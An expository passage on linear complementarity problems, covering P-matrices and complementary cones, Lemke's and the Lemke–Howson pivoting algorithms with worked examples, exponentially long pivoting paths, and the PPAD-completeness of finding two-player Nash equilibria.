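The matrices that reverse the sign of no nonzero vector are exactly the P-matrices, whose principal minors are all positive. Gordon and Shu (2021) show in *On the computational equivalence of co-NP refutations* how to use a principal submatrix of M with a zero or negative determinant to construct a nonzero vector whose sign M reverses.

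- If the determinant is zero, the submatrix sends some nonzero vector to zero.
- If it is negative, the submatrix has a negative real eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues multiply to a negative number and the complex ones come in pairs with positive products. An eigenvector for it changes sign in every nonzero coordinate.

In either case, filling the remaining coordinates with zeros gives the vector x.

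For the other direction, suppose M reverses the sign of a nonzero vector x. Let S be the set of coordinates in which x is nonzero, and M_S the submatrix of M with those rows and columns. On S, each entry of Mx is a zero or negative multiple of the corresponding entry of x, so (M_S + D)x_S = 0 for some diagonal matrix D with nonnegative entries. Since x_S is nonzero, det(M_S + D) = 0. This determinant expands to det M_S plus smaller principal minors multiplied by products of entries of D. It would be positive if all principal minors of M were positive, so at least one principal minor is not positive.

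The existence proof also carries over to P-matrices. Mᵀ has the same principal minors as M, so it is also a P-matrix and reverses the sign of no nonzero vector. This rules out the y in the feasibility step, which would be a nonzero vector whose sign Mᵀ reverses. It also means that the final inequality, (z_i − u_i)(Mᵀ(z − u))_i ≤ 0 for every i, gives z = u without summing over i. So if M is a P-matrix, LCP(M,q) has exactly one solution for every q.

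The converse is also true. If M is not a P-matrix, it reverses the sign of some nonzero x, meaning that x_i(Mx)_i ≤ 0 for every i. Write x = z − z', where z holds the positive entries of x and z' the negative ones with their signs removed, and split Mx = w − w' in the same way. Let q = w − Mz, which also equals w' − Mz'. Because x_i(Mx)_i is never positive, z_i and w_i cannot both be positive, and neither can z'_i and w'_i. So z and z' are two different solutions of LCP(M,q).

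These arguments prove that LCP(M,q) has exactly one solution for every q if and only if M is a P-matrix. Samelson, Thrall and Wesler proved this in 1958 as a theorem about partitioning space, six years before Lemke and Howson published their method for bimatrix games.

For an example of the failure, take

```
M =  [ 1  2 ]
     [ 2  1 ]
```

whose determinant is −3. It sends x = (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so it reverses the sign of x. The construction gives z = (1, 0), z' = (0, 1) and q = (−1, −1). Setting both slacks to zero gives a third solution, (1/3, 1/3).

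The Cournot market can have this matrix if marginal cost falls fast enough with output. Suppose producing x units costs cx − ½dx², so that each additional unit is cheaper than the one before. The diagonal entries of M become 2 − d, and the off-diagonal entries remain 1. M is a P-matrix as long as d < 1. At d = 3/2 its rows are (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), and doubling the slacks gives the matrix above. With c = 19/2 for both firms, q becomes (−1, −1). The market then has three equilibria, in which only the first firm produces, only the second produces, or both produce.

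### Complementary cones

The theorem also has a geometric interpretation. Rewriting w = Mz + q as q = w − Mz expresses q as a combination, with nonnegative weights, of the unit vectors e_i and the columns of −M. Complementarity means that for each i, we may use the i-th unit vector or the i-th column of −M, but not both. Each of the 2ⁿ choices gives a complementary cone, which consists of all nonnegative combinations of the chosen vectors. Solving the LCP means finding a cone that contains q. Miranda-Villatoro, Castaños and Franci (2023) explain in *Equivalence of Linear Complementarity Problems* that the number of solutions depends on how many cones contain q and on whether those cones are flat. A cone whose vectors are linearly independent gives one solution for each q in it, while a flat cone, whose vectors are linearly dependent, can give infinitely many.

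In two dimensions, we can describe each cone by the directions it covers, measured in degrees counterclockwise from e₁.

| Variables that may be positive | Cournot matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | Matrix [[1, 2], [2, 1]] |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 to 90 | 0 to 90 |
| z₁ only | 90 to 207 | 90 to 243 |
| both | 207 to 243 | 207 to 243 |
| z₂ only | 243 to 360 | 207 to 360 |

The Cournot cones cover the plane and overlap only at their edges. The vector (−9, −6), at 214 degrees, lies in the cone where both firms produce, and (−9, −3), at 198 degrees, lies in the cone where only firm 1 produces. The cones of the other matrix overlap between 207 and 243 degrees, and the vector (−1, −1), at 225 degrees, lies in three of them.

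The principal minors determine how neighbouring cones fit together. Two cones that differ in one choice share a face, and their remaining vectors lie on opposite sides of it exactly when the determinants of the two sets of vectors have opposite signs. For the cone that uses the columns of −M in a set S, Gordon and Shu compute the determinant as (−1)^|S| times the principal minor for S. Adding an element to S flips the sign of (−1)^|S|, so if all the minors are positive, neighbouring cones lie on opposite sides of their common face. Columbano, Fukuda and Jones (2008), in *An output-sensitive algorithm for multi-parametric LCPs with sufficient matrices*, note that the cones of a P-matrix and their faces form a polyhedral complex, so any two of them meet in a common face. This can fail for positive semidefinite matrices.

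Since the cones fit together without gaps or overlaps, the solution can't jump when q changes. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Linear Complementarity Systems* (2020) states that for a P-matrix, the solution is a piecewise linear function of q, with a fixed bound on how fast it can change. In the Cournot market with firm 1's cost held at 1, raising firm 2's cost by one unit lowers its output by 2/3 and raises firm 1's by 1/3, until firm 2's cost reaches 11/2, after which neither output changes. With the matrix [[1, 2], [2, 1]], by contrast, (1, 0) remains a solution as q moves from (−1, −1) to (−1, −2), but not beyond. Just past that point the only solution is close to (0, 2), so production switches abruptly from firm 1 to firm 2.

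### P-matrices that are not positive definite

Every positive definite matrix is a P-matrix, because if M reversed the sign of x, the sum x·Mx could not be positive. For symmetric matrices the two classes are the same. Without symmetry they differ, as the following matrix shows:

```
M =  [ 1  −3 ]
     [ 0   1 ]
```

The matrix M with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1) is a P-matrix because all its principal minors are 1, but it is not positive definite, since x·Mx = −1 for x = (1, 1). LCP(M, q) can be solved by back-substitution. The second row, w₂ = z₂ + q₂, gives z₂ as the larger of 0 and −q₂, and the first row is then a one-variable problem that determines z₁. The same method works for any triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. Pratihar, Gowda and Sivakumar (2026), in *Linear complementarity properties of some classes of banded matrices*, prove that if a triangular M has a diagonal entry that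 is not positive, there is a q for which LCP(M, q) has no solution.

This example is nearly positive definite, in that we only have to change the units. Multiplying the second slack by 3 changes no solution of the LCP but replaces the second row by (0, 3), and then x·Mx = x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + 3x₂², which is positive for every nonzero x. If such a rescaling always existed, P-matrices would add little to positive definite ones. But it doesn't exist for

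```
M =  [ 1  3  0 ]
     [ 0  1  3 ]
     [ 3  0  1 ]
```

This is a P-matrix, since its smaller principal minors are all 1 and its determinant is 28. But multiplying its rows by positive numbers d₁, d₂, d₃ cannot make it positive definite. If it did, the vector (1, −1, 0) would give d₁ + d₂ − 3d₁ > 0, so d₂ > 2d₁. In the same way, (0, 1, −1) would give d₃ > 2d₂, and (−1, 0, 1) would give d₁ > 2d₃. Together these imply d₁ > 8d₁, which is impossible for positive d₁. Changing the units of z as well doesn't help, because it affects positive definiteness in the same way as changing the row multipliers.

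### Existence without uniqueness, and the reverse

M is a Q-matrix if LCP(M,q) has at least one solution for every q, that is, if the complementary cones cover the whole space. Every P-matrix is a Q-matrix, but the converse is false. Pratihar and colleagues cite a result that a matrix with no negative entries is a Q-matrix exactly when its diagonal is positive, so [[1, 2], [2, 1]] is a Q-matrix. A Q-matrix can also have a negative diagonal. Under their classification of two-by-two matrices, [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] is a Q-matrix because its diagonal is negative, its other entries are positive and its determinant is negative. They note that there is no simple characterization for larger matrices.

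According to Sivakumar, Sushmitha and Wendler (2020), in *Karamardian Matrices*, researchers most often use a theorem of Karamardian to prove that a matrix is a Q-matrix. By this theorem, M is a Q-matrix if z = 0 is the only solution of both LCP(M,0) and LCP(M,d) for some vector d with positive entries. Both conditions hold for [[1, 2], [2, 1]], because if z ≥ 0 has a positive entry, then every entry of Mz is positive, and complementarity fails.

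The matrices of two-player games are not Q-matrices. In the version with positive costs, M is nonnegative with a zero diagonal, so LCP(M,q) has no solution for some q. The equilibrium LCP has q = −e, and Nash's theorem guarantees a solution only for that q. Economic models may therefore always have an equilibrium even though LCP(M,q) is not solvable for every q.

For some other classes of matrices, the solution set is always convex but may be empty. M is column sufficient if, whenever x_i(Mx)_i ≤ 0 for every i, all these products are zero. If z and z' solve the same LCP, with w = Mz + q and w' = Mz' + q, this implies z_i w'_i = z'_i w_i = 0 for every i. Every convex combination of z and z' is then also a solution, so the solution set is convex. Positive semidefinite matrices are column sufficient because the products x_i(Mx)_i sum to xᵀMx ≥ 0, so if none of them is positive, they are all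 zero. The 1×1 matrix M = 0 is positive semidefinite, but LCP(M,q) has no solution for q = −1.

The Cournot market with d = 1 lies between the case with one equilibrium and the case with three. Every entry of M is then 1, so M is positive semidefinite and a Q-matrix, but not a P-matrix. If the two firms have the same c, any division of the output 10 − c between them is an equilibrium, so the solutions form a line segment. If one firm has a lower c, it serves the whole market and the equilibrium is unique. So a matrix that is not a P-matrix can still give a unique solution for most q.

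### Recognising a P-matrix

Since x·(M + Mᵀ)x = 2x·Mx, M is positive definite exactly when the symmetric matrix M + Mᵀ is. We can check this by running Gaussian elimination on M + Mᵀ without row exchanges and seeing whether all the pivots are positive, which takes O(n³) arithmetic operations. Checking whether M is a P-matrix directly from the definition means computing 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors. Coxson (1994), in *The P-matrix problem is co-NP-complete*, proved that no polynomial-time test works for every matrix unless P = NP.

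Foniok (2007), in *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete*, gives the full proof in three steps. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is NP-complete and asks whether we can divide the vertices of a graph into two groups with at least K edges between them.

1. Build a matrix A from the graph so that z·Ay, where y and z are vectors of ones and minus ones, is largest when y describes the largest cut. The cut question then becomes whether z·Ay can reach some number t.
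2. Ask whether we can make the inverse of A singular by changing each entry by at most 1/t. If z·Ay = r with r ≥ t, we can, because subtracting (1/r)yzᵀ changes every entry by 1/r and gives a matrix that sends Ay to zero. A theorem of Rohn's supplies the converse.
3. Turn this into a question about principal minors. The allowed matrices form a box, and the determinant is linear in each entry separately. So it is nonzero throughout the box exactly when it has the same sign at every corner. Each corner raises some of the entries from their lowest values to their highest. The determinant there, divided by the determinant at the lowest corner, is a principal minor of a certain matrix with n² rows, namely the minor for the set of raised entries.

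The box therefore contains a singular matrix exactly when the matrix with n² rows is not a P-matrix. When n = 1, the box is an interval from a to b, and the matrix is the single number b/a. This number is positive when a and b have the same sign, which is when the interval does not contain zero.

A principal minor that isn't positive proves that M is not a P-matrix, and so does a nonzero vector whose sign M reverses. Two different solutions of LCP(M,q) for the same q also prove it, because their difference is such a vector. Gordon and Shu give a polynomial-time method for finding a nonpositive principal minor from a vector whose sign M reverses. It repeatedly reduces the number of nonzero coordinates in the vector and computes about n² determinants.

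The result concerns arbitrary matrices, but a model's structure often settles whether M is a P-matrix. For example, M is a P-matrix if each diagonal entry is positive and larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. To see this, take any nonzero x and let i be the coordinate where |x_i| is largest. The diagonal term then outweighs all the others in (Mx)_i, so x_i(Mx)_i > 0. In a market, this condition means that each firm's own output affects its marginal profit more than all its rivals' outputs together. The Cournot matrix with three or more firms does not satisfy it, though that matrix is positive definite. Hladík (2019) notes in *Stability of the linear complementarity problem properties under interval uncertainty* that testing for column sufficiency is coNP-hard, so in general it is no easier than testing for P-matrices.

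### Uniqueness and speed

The theorem guarantees exactly one solution but doesn't identify which of the 2ⁿ cones contains q, so it does not by itself give a fast way to find that solution.

The existence proof replaces the search through cones with a quadratic program. If M is positive definite, this program is convex and can be solved in polynomial time. If M is only a P-matrix, the objective z·(Mz + q) may curve downwards in some directions. The proof still shows that every point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions solves the LCP, so a method that keeps reducing the objective can't get stuck at a wrong answer. However, it may need a very large number of steps. No one has found an algorithm that solves LCP(M,q) in polynomial time for every P-matrix M.

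## Solving an LCP by complementary pivoting

Lemke's algorithm looks for a complementary cone that contains q. It starts in a cone where the solution is obvious and moves between neighbouring cones. Each move is a pivot, in which one variable becomes positive and another becomes zero. The method solves every P-matrix problem and many other LCPs, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows the same kind of path.

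### Lemke's algorithm

If q ≥ 0, then z = 0 is a solution. Otherwise, choose a covering vector d whose entries are all positive, usually (1, …, 1), and add a multiple z₀ of it:

w = q + Mz + z₀d, with z, w and z₀ nonnegative and z_i w_i = 0 for every i.

A solution of this larger problem with z₀ = 0 solves LCP(M,q). When z₀ is large enough, z = 0 and w = q + z₀d is a solution, so the algorithm starts there and searches for a path to z₀ = 0. We call z_i and w_i complements of each other.

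1. Keep z = 0 and lower z₀ until some w_i reaches zero.
2. Raise the complement of the variable that has just reached zero (the entering variable). The positive variables adjust so that the equations stay true, and all the others stay at zero.
3. Stop when one of the positive variables reaches zero (the leaving variable). If it is z₀, the current z solves LCP(M,q). Otherwise, go back to step 2.
4. If no variable ever reaches zero, the entering variable can rise forever. The algorithm then stops on a ray, without a solution.

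Step 2 preserves complementarity because it only raises a variable whose complement is zero.

Take the example that opened the report, with covering vector (1, 1):

- w₁ = −5 + 2z₁ + z₂ + z₀,
- w₂ = −6 + z₁ + 2z₂ + z₀.

With z = 0, the smallest z₀ that keeps both slacks nonnegative is 6, which gives w = (1, 0). Since w₂ is zero, z₂ enters. Keeping w₂ at zero requires z₀ = 6 − 2z₂, and therefore w₁ = 1 − z₂. At z₂ = 1, w₁ reaches zero while z₀ is 4, so z₁ enters. Keeping both slacks at zero gives z₂ = 1 + z₁ and z₀ = 4 − 3z₁. At z₁ = 4/3, z₀ reaches zero and leaves.

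| Entering | Leaving | z₀ | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | w₂ | 6 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z₂ | w₁ | 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| z₁ | z₀ | 0 | (4/3, 7/3) | (0, 0) |

This LCP describes a Cournot market in which the firms have unit costs 5 and 4, and z₀ acts as a per-unit tax on both firms. At a tax of 6, neither firm produces. The firm with unit cost 4 starts producing when the tax falls below 6, and the other firm starts when it falls below 4. As z₀ falls from 6 to 0, the vector q + z₀d moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (−5, −6). It first crosses the cone in which only z₂ is positive, then enters the cone in which both z₁ and z₂ are positive at (−1, −2).

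### Why the path never repeats

The nonnegative solutions of w = q + Mz + z₀d form a polyhedron, and each pivot moves along an edge from one vertex to the next. Suppose the problem is nondegenerate, meaning here that two positive variables never reach zero at the same time. At every vertex before the end, z₀ is positive and exactly one pair z_i, w_i has both variables equal to zero. The path can leave the vertex only by raising z_i or raising w_i, and since it arrived along one of these two edges, it must leave along the other.

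The path can't return to a vertex, because it would need a third edge there. This includes the first vertex, where one of the two edges is the initial ray, along which z = 0 and z₀ is arbitrarily large. Since there are finitely many vertices, the path ends at a solution or on another ray, called a secondary ray.

If two variables reach zero together, either can leave the basis, and a careless choice can make the algorithm cycle. The standard remedy is to replace q by q + (ε, ε², …, εⁿ) for a very small positive ε. This breaks every tie consistently, and the algorithm can apply the resulting tie-breaking rule without giving ε a numerical value. Savani points out that the rule has to apply from the first step, where Murty's textbook allowed any choice among tied variables.

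Nothing in this argument requires z₀ to fall at every pivot. Take the matrix [[1, 2], [2, 1]], whose cones overlap, with q = (−2, −5) and d = (1, 3):

| Entering | Leaving | z₀ | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | w₁ | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| z₁ | w₂ | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| z₂ | z₁ | 8/5 | (0, 1/5) | (0, 0) |
| w₁ | z₀ | 0 | (0, 5) | (8, 0) |

For every z₀ between 1 and 8/5, the larger problem has three solutions, and the path passes through all of them. A method that only lowered z₀ would get stuck at z₀ = 1. If M is a P-matrix, there is one solution for each z₀, so z₀ decreases along the path until it reaches 0.

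### When a ray is impossible

A ray need not mean that the LCP has no solution. With covering vector (1, 1), take

```
M =  [ −1  3 ]      q =  [ −2 ]
     [  0  1 ]           [ −1 ]
```

The first step gives z₀ = 2 and w = (0, 1), and then z₁ enters. Keeping w₁ at zero requires z₀ = 2 + z₁, and w₂ becomes 1 + z₁. Both grow with z₁, so the algorithm stops on a ray, although z = (0, 1) is a solution. For some classes of matrices, however, the algorithm never stops on a ray, or does so only when no solution exists.

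Suppose the path ends on a secondary ray that starts at the point (w, z₀, z). Moving along it changes z by multiples of a vector r, w by multiples of s, and z₀ by multiples of a number t. None of these can be negative, because the corresponding variable would eventually become negative. Since every point on the ray satisfies the equations and complementarity,

s = Mr + td, r·s = 0, r·w = 0 and z·s = 0.

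The vector r can't be zero. If it were, t would be positive and every entry of s = td would be positive, so z would have to be zero and the ray would be the initial one.

**Strictly copositive matrices.** Substituting s = Mr + td into r·s = 0 gives

r·Mr + t(d·r) = 0.

If M is strictly copositive, the first term is positive because r is nonnegative and nonzero, and the second term can't be negative. This is a contradiction, so there is no ray, and the algorithm finds a solution for every q. Every strictly copositive matrix is therefore a Q-matrix.

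**P-matrices.** The products r_i s_i are all zero, so r_i(Mr)_i = −t d_i r_i ≤ 0 for every i. M therefore reverses the sign of r, which a P-matrix never does to a nonzero vector. So Lemke's algorithm cannot end on a ray when M is a P-matrix, and it solves every such problem. If it does end on a ray, r proves that M is not a P-matrix, and Gordon and Shu's method can use r to find a principal minor that is not positive.

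**Copositive-plus matrices.** A copositive matrix M is copositive-plus if (M + Mᵀ)r = 0 for every r ≥ 0 with r·Mr = 0. If M is merely copositive, the equation above only tells us that both terms are zero, so t = 0, r·Mr = 0 and Mr = s ≥ 0. We also need the sign of q·r. Since M is copositive, (z + λr)·M(z + λr) ≥ 0 for every λ ≥ 0. Dropping the terms that are zero leaves z·Mz + λ r·Mz ≥ 0, so r·Mz can't be negative. Then r·w = 0 gives

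q·r = −r·Mz − z₀(d·r) < 0.

If M is copositive-plus, then Mᵀr = −Mr ≤ 0. Suppose some z* ≥ 0 satisfied Mz* + q ≥ 0. Then r·(Mz* + q) would be nonnegative, but it equals z*·Mᵀr + q·r, which is negative. So no such z* exists, and the LCP has no solution. For a copositive-plus matrix, Lemke's algorithm therefore either solves the LCP or proves that it has no solution.

Positive semidefinite matrices are copositive-plus. If x·Mx is never negative and r·Mr = 0, then r minimizes x·Mx, so the gradient (M + Mᵀ)r is zero. Lemke's algorithm therefore solves every linear program and convex quadratic program or ends in a ray, in which case the program is infeasible or unbounded. On a linear program, it becomes a known variant of the simplex method, Dantzig's pivoting algorithm.

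For matrices that are copositive but not copositive-plus, whether the algorithm succeeds can depend on q. The calculation above shows that it can end on a ray only if there is a nonnegative r with r·Mr = 0, Mr ≥ 0 and q·r < 0. If no such r exists, it finds a solution. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used this condition to prove that the algorithm works on the sequence form of a game tree.

The LCP for two-player games with positive costs fails this condition. Its matrix is copositive, but it has two zero blocks on the diagonal, and with d = e the algorithm immediately ends on a ray, even though every game has an equilibrium. If the slack of some row leaves first, the probability of that row enters. Raising it increases the slacks of the columns and does not affect z₀ or the slacks of the rows, so no basic variable falls to zero. This problem can be avoided by combining the players' roles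 in one symmetric game, as Gale, Kuhn and Tucker did, and writing that game with positive costs. Every entry of M is then positive, so M is strictly copositive and the algorithm always finds an equilibrium.

The signs of the covering vector d matter too. Savani gives a three-by-three matrix with only positive entries on which the path ends on a ray because d is negative.

Economists and computer scientists still use complementary pivoting to prove that an equilibrium with rational values exists. *Constant-Factor EFX Exists for Chores* (2024), on dividing unwanted tasks fairly, is a recent example. Such arguments can also show that a problem belongs to PPAD, the class of search problems in which following a path leads to a solution. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) notes that these proofs almost inevitably have to rule out rays. For some LCPs, no variant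 of Lemke's algorithm is known to work, which is why Klimm and Warode developed new pivoting methods in 2020.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In the payoff version of the game LCP, every entry of q is 1, so Lemke's algorithm would stop at once with z = 0, the artificial equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm starts at this solution and searches for a different one.

We number the rows and columns of the game from 1 to m + n and say that a point has label i if z_i = 0 or w_i = 0. This means that strategy i is unused or a best response. A solution has every label. The algorithm chooses a label k and drops it, temporarily allowing z_k and w_k to both be positive. It raises z_k from zero and then pivots as before, always letting the complement of the leaving variable enter, until z_k or w_k reaches zero.

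In the worked game, number the rows 1 and 2 and the columns 3 and 4. If we drop label 1, x'₁ rises until w₃ = 1 − 2x'₁ − x'₂ reaches zero, and then y'₁ rises until w₁ = 1 − 3y'₁ − y'₂ does:

| Entering | Leaving | x' | y' | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| x'₁ | w₃ | (1/2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1/2) |
| y'₁ | w₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/3, 0) | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/2) |

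The row player starts with the first row. The column player's best response is the first column, and the first row is the best response to that column, so the path ends at the pure equilibrium with payoffs 3 and 2. Dropping label 3 leads to the same equilibrium, and dropping label 2 or 4 leads to the other pure equilibrium.

No path from the artificial equilibrium reaches the mixed one, but a path can start at any solution. If we drop label 1 at the second pure equilibrium, x'₁ enters and w₃ leaves, then y'₁ enters and w₁ leaves, and the path ends at the mixed equilibrium, x' = (2/5, 1/5) and y' = (1/5, 2/5). With label 1 dropped, the four solutions are the ends of two paths. The solutions of any nondegenerate game pair up like this, so their number is even, and leaving out the artificial one gives the odd number of equilibria mentioned earlier. Von Stengel also proves that the two ends of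 a path have opposite signs, which he defines with determinants, and that every path has a direction.

A pivoting path can pass through mixed strategies before it ends. In von Stengel's three-by-two game, the row player's payoffs in the three rows are (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6), and the column player's are (3, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Suppose we drop the label of the second row.

1. The row player starts with the second row, and the column player's best response is the second column.
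2. Against that column, the third row gives 6 and the second only 5, so the third row becomes the best response.
3. The third row enters the row player's mix until the first column is as good as the second.
4. The first column then enters the column player's mix until the second row is as good as the third.

The path has found the dropped label again, and it ends at x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) and y = (1/3, 2/3).

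All payoffs are positive, so the inequalities Ay' ≤ e and Bᵀx' ≤ e bound the region and the algorithm cannot end on a ray. Every path from the artificial equilibrium therefore ends at an equilibrium of the game. This proves, without a fixed-point theorem, that an equilibrium exists. If the game is degenerate, the same tie-breaking rule as before keeps the path unique.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm and Lemke's algorithm can each simulate the other. Savani shows that if we write a symmetric game with costs, dropping label k in the Lemke–Howson algorithm amounts to running Lemke's algorithm with a covering vector that has −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The slack of strategy k then has an extra −z₀, so z₀ acts as a subsidy for using that strategy. When the subsidy is large, the players use only strategy k, and the path ends at an equilibrium when the subsidy reaches zero. Lemke's algorithm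 takes one or two more pivots because z₀ must enter and leave. Conversely, McLennan and Tourky obtain the paths of Lemke's algorithm for an LCP with matrix −G by running the Lemke–Howson algorithm on the imitation game made from G. Every second step of the Lemke–Howson path is a step of Lemke's path.

### Exponentially long paths

The path can't repeat a vertex, but the polyhedron can have exponentially many vertices. Murty in 1978 and Fathi in 1979 constructed LCPs on which one pivoting path visits exponentially many vertices, as Klee and Minty had done for the simplex method in 1972. These examples don't rule out a short path from another starting label.

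Walter Morris ruled this out for Lemke paths in 1994. He used dual cyclic polytopes, which have the most vertices possible for their dimension and number of facets (flat faces of the highest dimension). In even dimension d with 2d facets, we can write each vertex as a string of 2d bits, with a one for each facet that contains the vertex. The valid strings have exactly d ones, in runs of even length if we treat the string as a circle. Moving along an edge shifts an even block of ones by one place, as when 110 becomes 011, so we can follow a path by moving bits, without arithmetic.

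In Morris's examples, the longest path grows like 1.55^d and the shortest like 1.25^d. These examples are LCPs for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. The ordinary Lemke–Howson algorithm, which treats x' and y' separately, solves those games in two or three steps because they also have pure equilibria that are not symmetric. The imitation games made from them lack these pure equilibria, and their Lemke–Howson paths are exponentially long whichever label we drop.

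Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed d-by-d games with longer paths. For each player, the inequalities of the game LCP define a dual cyclic polytope with 2d facets. The order of the labels matters. With d = 4, the positions in the first string have the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and those in the second have 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7. A pair of vertices solves the LCP if its strings together have a one for every label. Only two pairs do, the artificial equilibrium and an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies. Every path has to go from one to the other. Here is the start and end of the path for dropped label 1:

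| Step | First string | Second string | Label found |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 11110000 | 00001111 | none |
| 1 | 01111000 | 00001111 | 5 |
| 2 | 01111000 | 00011011 | 4 |
| 3 | 01101100 | 00011011 | 6 |
| 20 | 00001111 | 11110000 | 1 |

Each step finds a label that the other string already has, so the next step drops it there. The blocks of ones move back and forth many times before they have all changed sides. Savani and von Stengel's proof shows that the path in dimension d contains copies of the paths in dimension d − 2, and that the numbers of vertices on its segments are Fibonacci numbers. The longest path therefore grows like 2.06^d and the shortest like 1.43^d. Savani lists the number of steps for small d:

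| d | Morris, shortest | Morris, longest | Savani and von Stengel, shortest | Savani and von Stengel, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 88 |
| 8 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 376 |
| 10 | 22 | 98 | 68 | 1,596 |

Savani's formula gives about 126 million steps for a game with 50 strategies per player if we drop the best label, and 5.5 × 10^15 if we drop the worst.

Support enumeration, which tries one set of positive variables after another, solves these square games easily because the natural first guess, that both players use all their strategies, is correct. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed d-by-2d games in which the column player uses only d of the 2d columns, and they shuffled the columns. The Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long, and guessing supports at random takes about 0.7 × 1.66^d attempts on average. But these games are not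 hard for someone who knows how they were made, since Savani gives a special sequence of d pivots that finds an equilibrium of any of them.

### Typical running times

Long paths seem to occur only with carefully arranged matrices. The simplex method also takes exponentially many steps in the worst case but usually works well in practice. Adler and Megiddo proved in 1985 that the average number of steps on random linear programs grows quadratically for the simplex variant that corresponds to Lemke's algorithm.

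The choice of covering vector d can greatly affect the number of pivoting steps. Savani reports a 1986 result of Megiddo's that, for the same random LCPs, the expected number of steps is exponential with the usual d = (1, …, 1) but only quadratic with d = (ε, ε², …, εⁿ) for a tiny ε. The guarantees against rays for the matrix classes above hold for any positive d.

Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that random games are very likely to have an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few strategies, which support enumeration finds quickly. That result does not cover the Lemke–Howson algorithm. Savani listed as open questions the algorithm's expected running time on random games and whether choosing the covering vector at random would make the exponential games easy on average. For Z-matrices, by contrast, pivoting takes at most n steps.

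## The hardness of two-player equilibrium and the games that avoid it

The Lemke–Howson algorithm does not solve every two-player game in polynomial time, because its pivoting paths can be exponentially long. Another algorithm might, but no one has found one. The main evidence that none exists comes from the complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994 and which is defined using only the basic structure of a pivoting path.

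### Paths with a known end

If every node in a directed graph has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. A node s with an outgoing arrow and no incoming arrow is one end of a path, so that path must have another end. Given s, the task is to find any end other than s, on the same path or a different one.

For example, let the nodes be the numbers 0 to 7, with arrows 0→5→3, 6→2 and 1→4→7→1, and let s = 0. The correct answers are 3, 6 and 2.

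The task gets difficult when the graph is too large to write down. Each node is named by a string of n bits, so there can be 2^n nodes. The input consists of two circuits that compute the successor and predecessor of any node. Following the path from s always works, but it may take about 2^n steps. This problem is called End-of-Line. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it.

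Finding an equilibrium is in PPAD because of the Lemke–Howson paths. For a fixed label k to be dropped, the nodes are the vertices that have every label except possibly k, and each node's name lists the variables that are positive there. One pivot, which only requires solving linear equations, leads to a neighbouring node. The sign of a determinant gives the direction of the arrow, so we can compute the next node without knowing the earlier part of the path. The artificial equilibrium serves as s, and every other end of a path is an equilibrium of the game.

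*A direct reduction of PPAD Lemke-verified linear complementarity problems to bimatrix games* (Adler and Verma, 2013) builds the same kind of graph from Lemke's algorithm. The graph's endpoints are the solutions of LCP(M,q) and the secondary rays. The LCP therefore belongs to PPAD whenever a secondary ray proves that no solution exists or that M is outside the promised class. This covers strictly copositive, copositive-plus and sufficient matrices, as well as the P-matrix problem of finding either a solution or a proof that M is not a P-matrix.

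### Why NP-completeness is the wrong notion

Every finite two-player game has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists can't be NP-complete unless P = NP. Finding an equilibrium could in principle still be NP-hard, but Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved in 1991 that this would imply NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false.

Suppose we could translate every logical formula into a game so that any equilibrium of the game gave us either an assignment that makes the formula true or the verdict that there is none. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of that fact, just as every satisfiable formula does. The certificate would be an equilibrium of the formula's game, since anyone could redo the translation, check the equilibrium and read off the verdict.

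Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, or one that gives a player at least a given payoff. Nash's theorem guarantees only that a game has at least one equilibrium.

### The completeness theorem

Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists relies on Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) asked whether this reliance is inherent, and answered by proving that finding approximate fixed points reduces to finding equilibria of games with a few players. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the hardness result to two players by proving that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete.

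The proof turns an End-of-Line graph into a continuous function whose approximate fixed points reveal the ends of paths. It then builds a game that computes this function, with many players who each choose 0 or 1. The probability that a player chooses 1 represents a number, and small groups of players do arithmetic on these numbers. To add the numbers of players a and b, for instance, we introduce two more players, c and w.

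- If w plays 0, w earns one unit for each of a and b who plays 1. If w plays 1, w earns one unit if c plays 1.
- Player c earns one unit for choosing a different action from w.

If c's probability of playing 1 were above the sum of the other two, w would play 1 and c would then play 0, a contradiction. If it is below the sum, w plays 0 and c plays 1 for certain, so the sum must be larger than 1. In equilibrium, c's probability is therefore the sum, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. In the last step, two players replace all the small players, each acting for half of them. A side game with large payoffs makes each of the two spread their probability almost evenly over the small players they represent.

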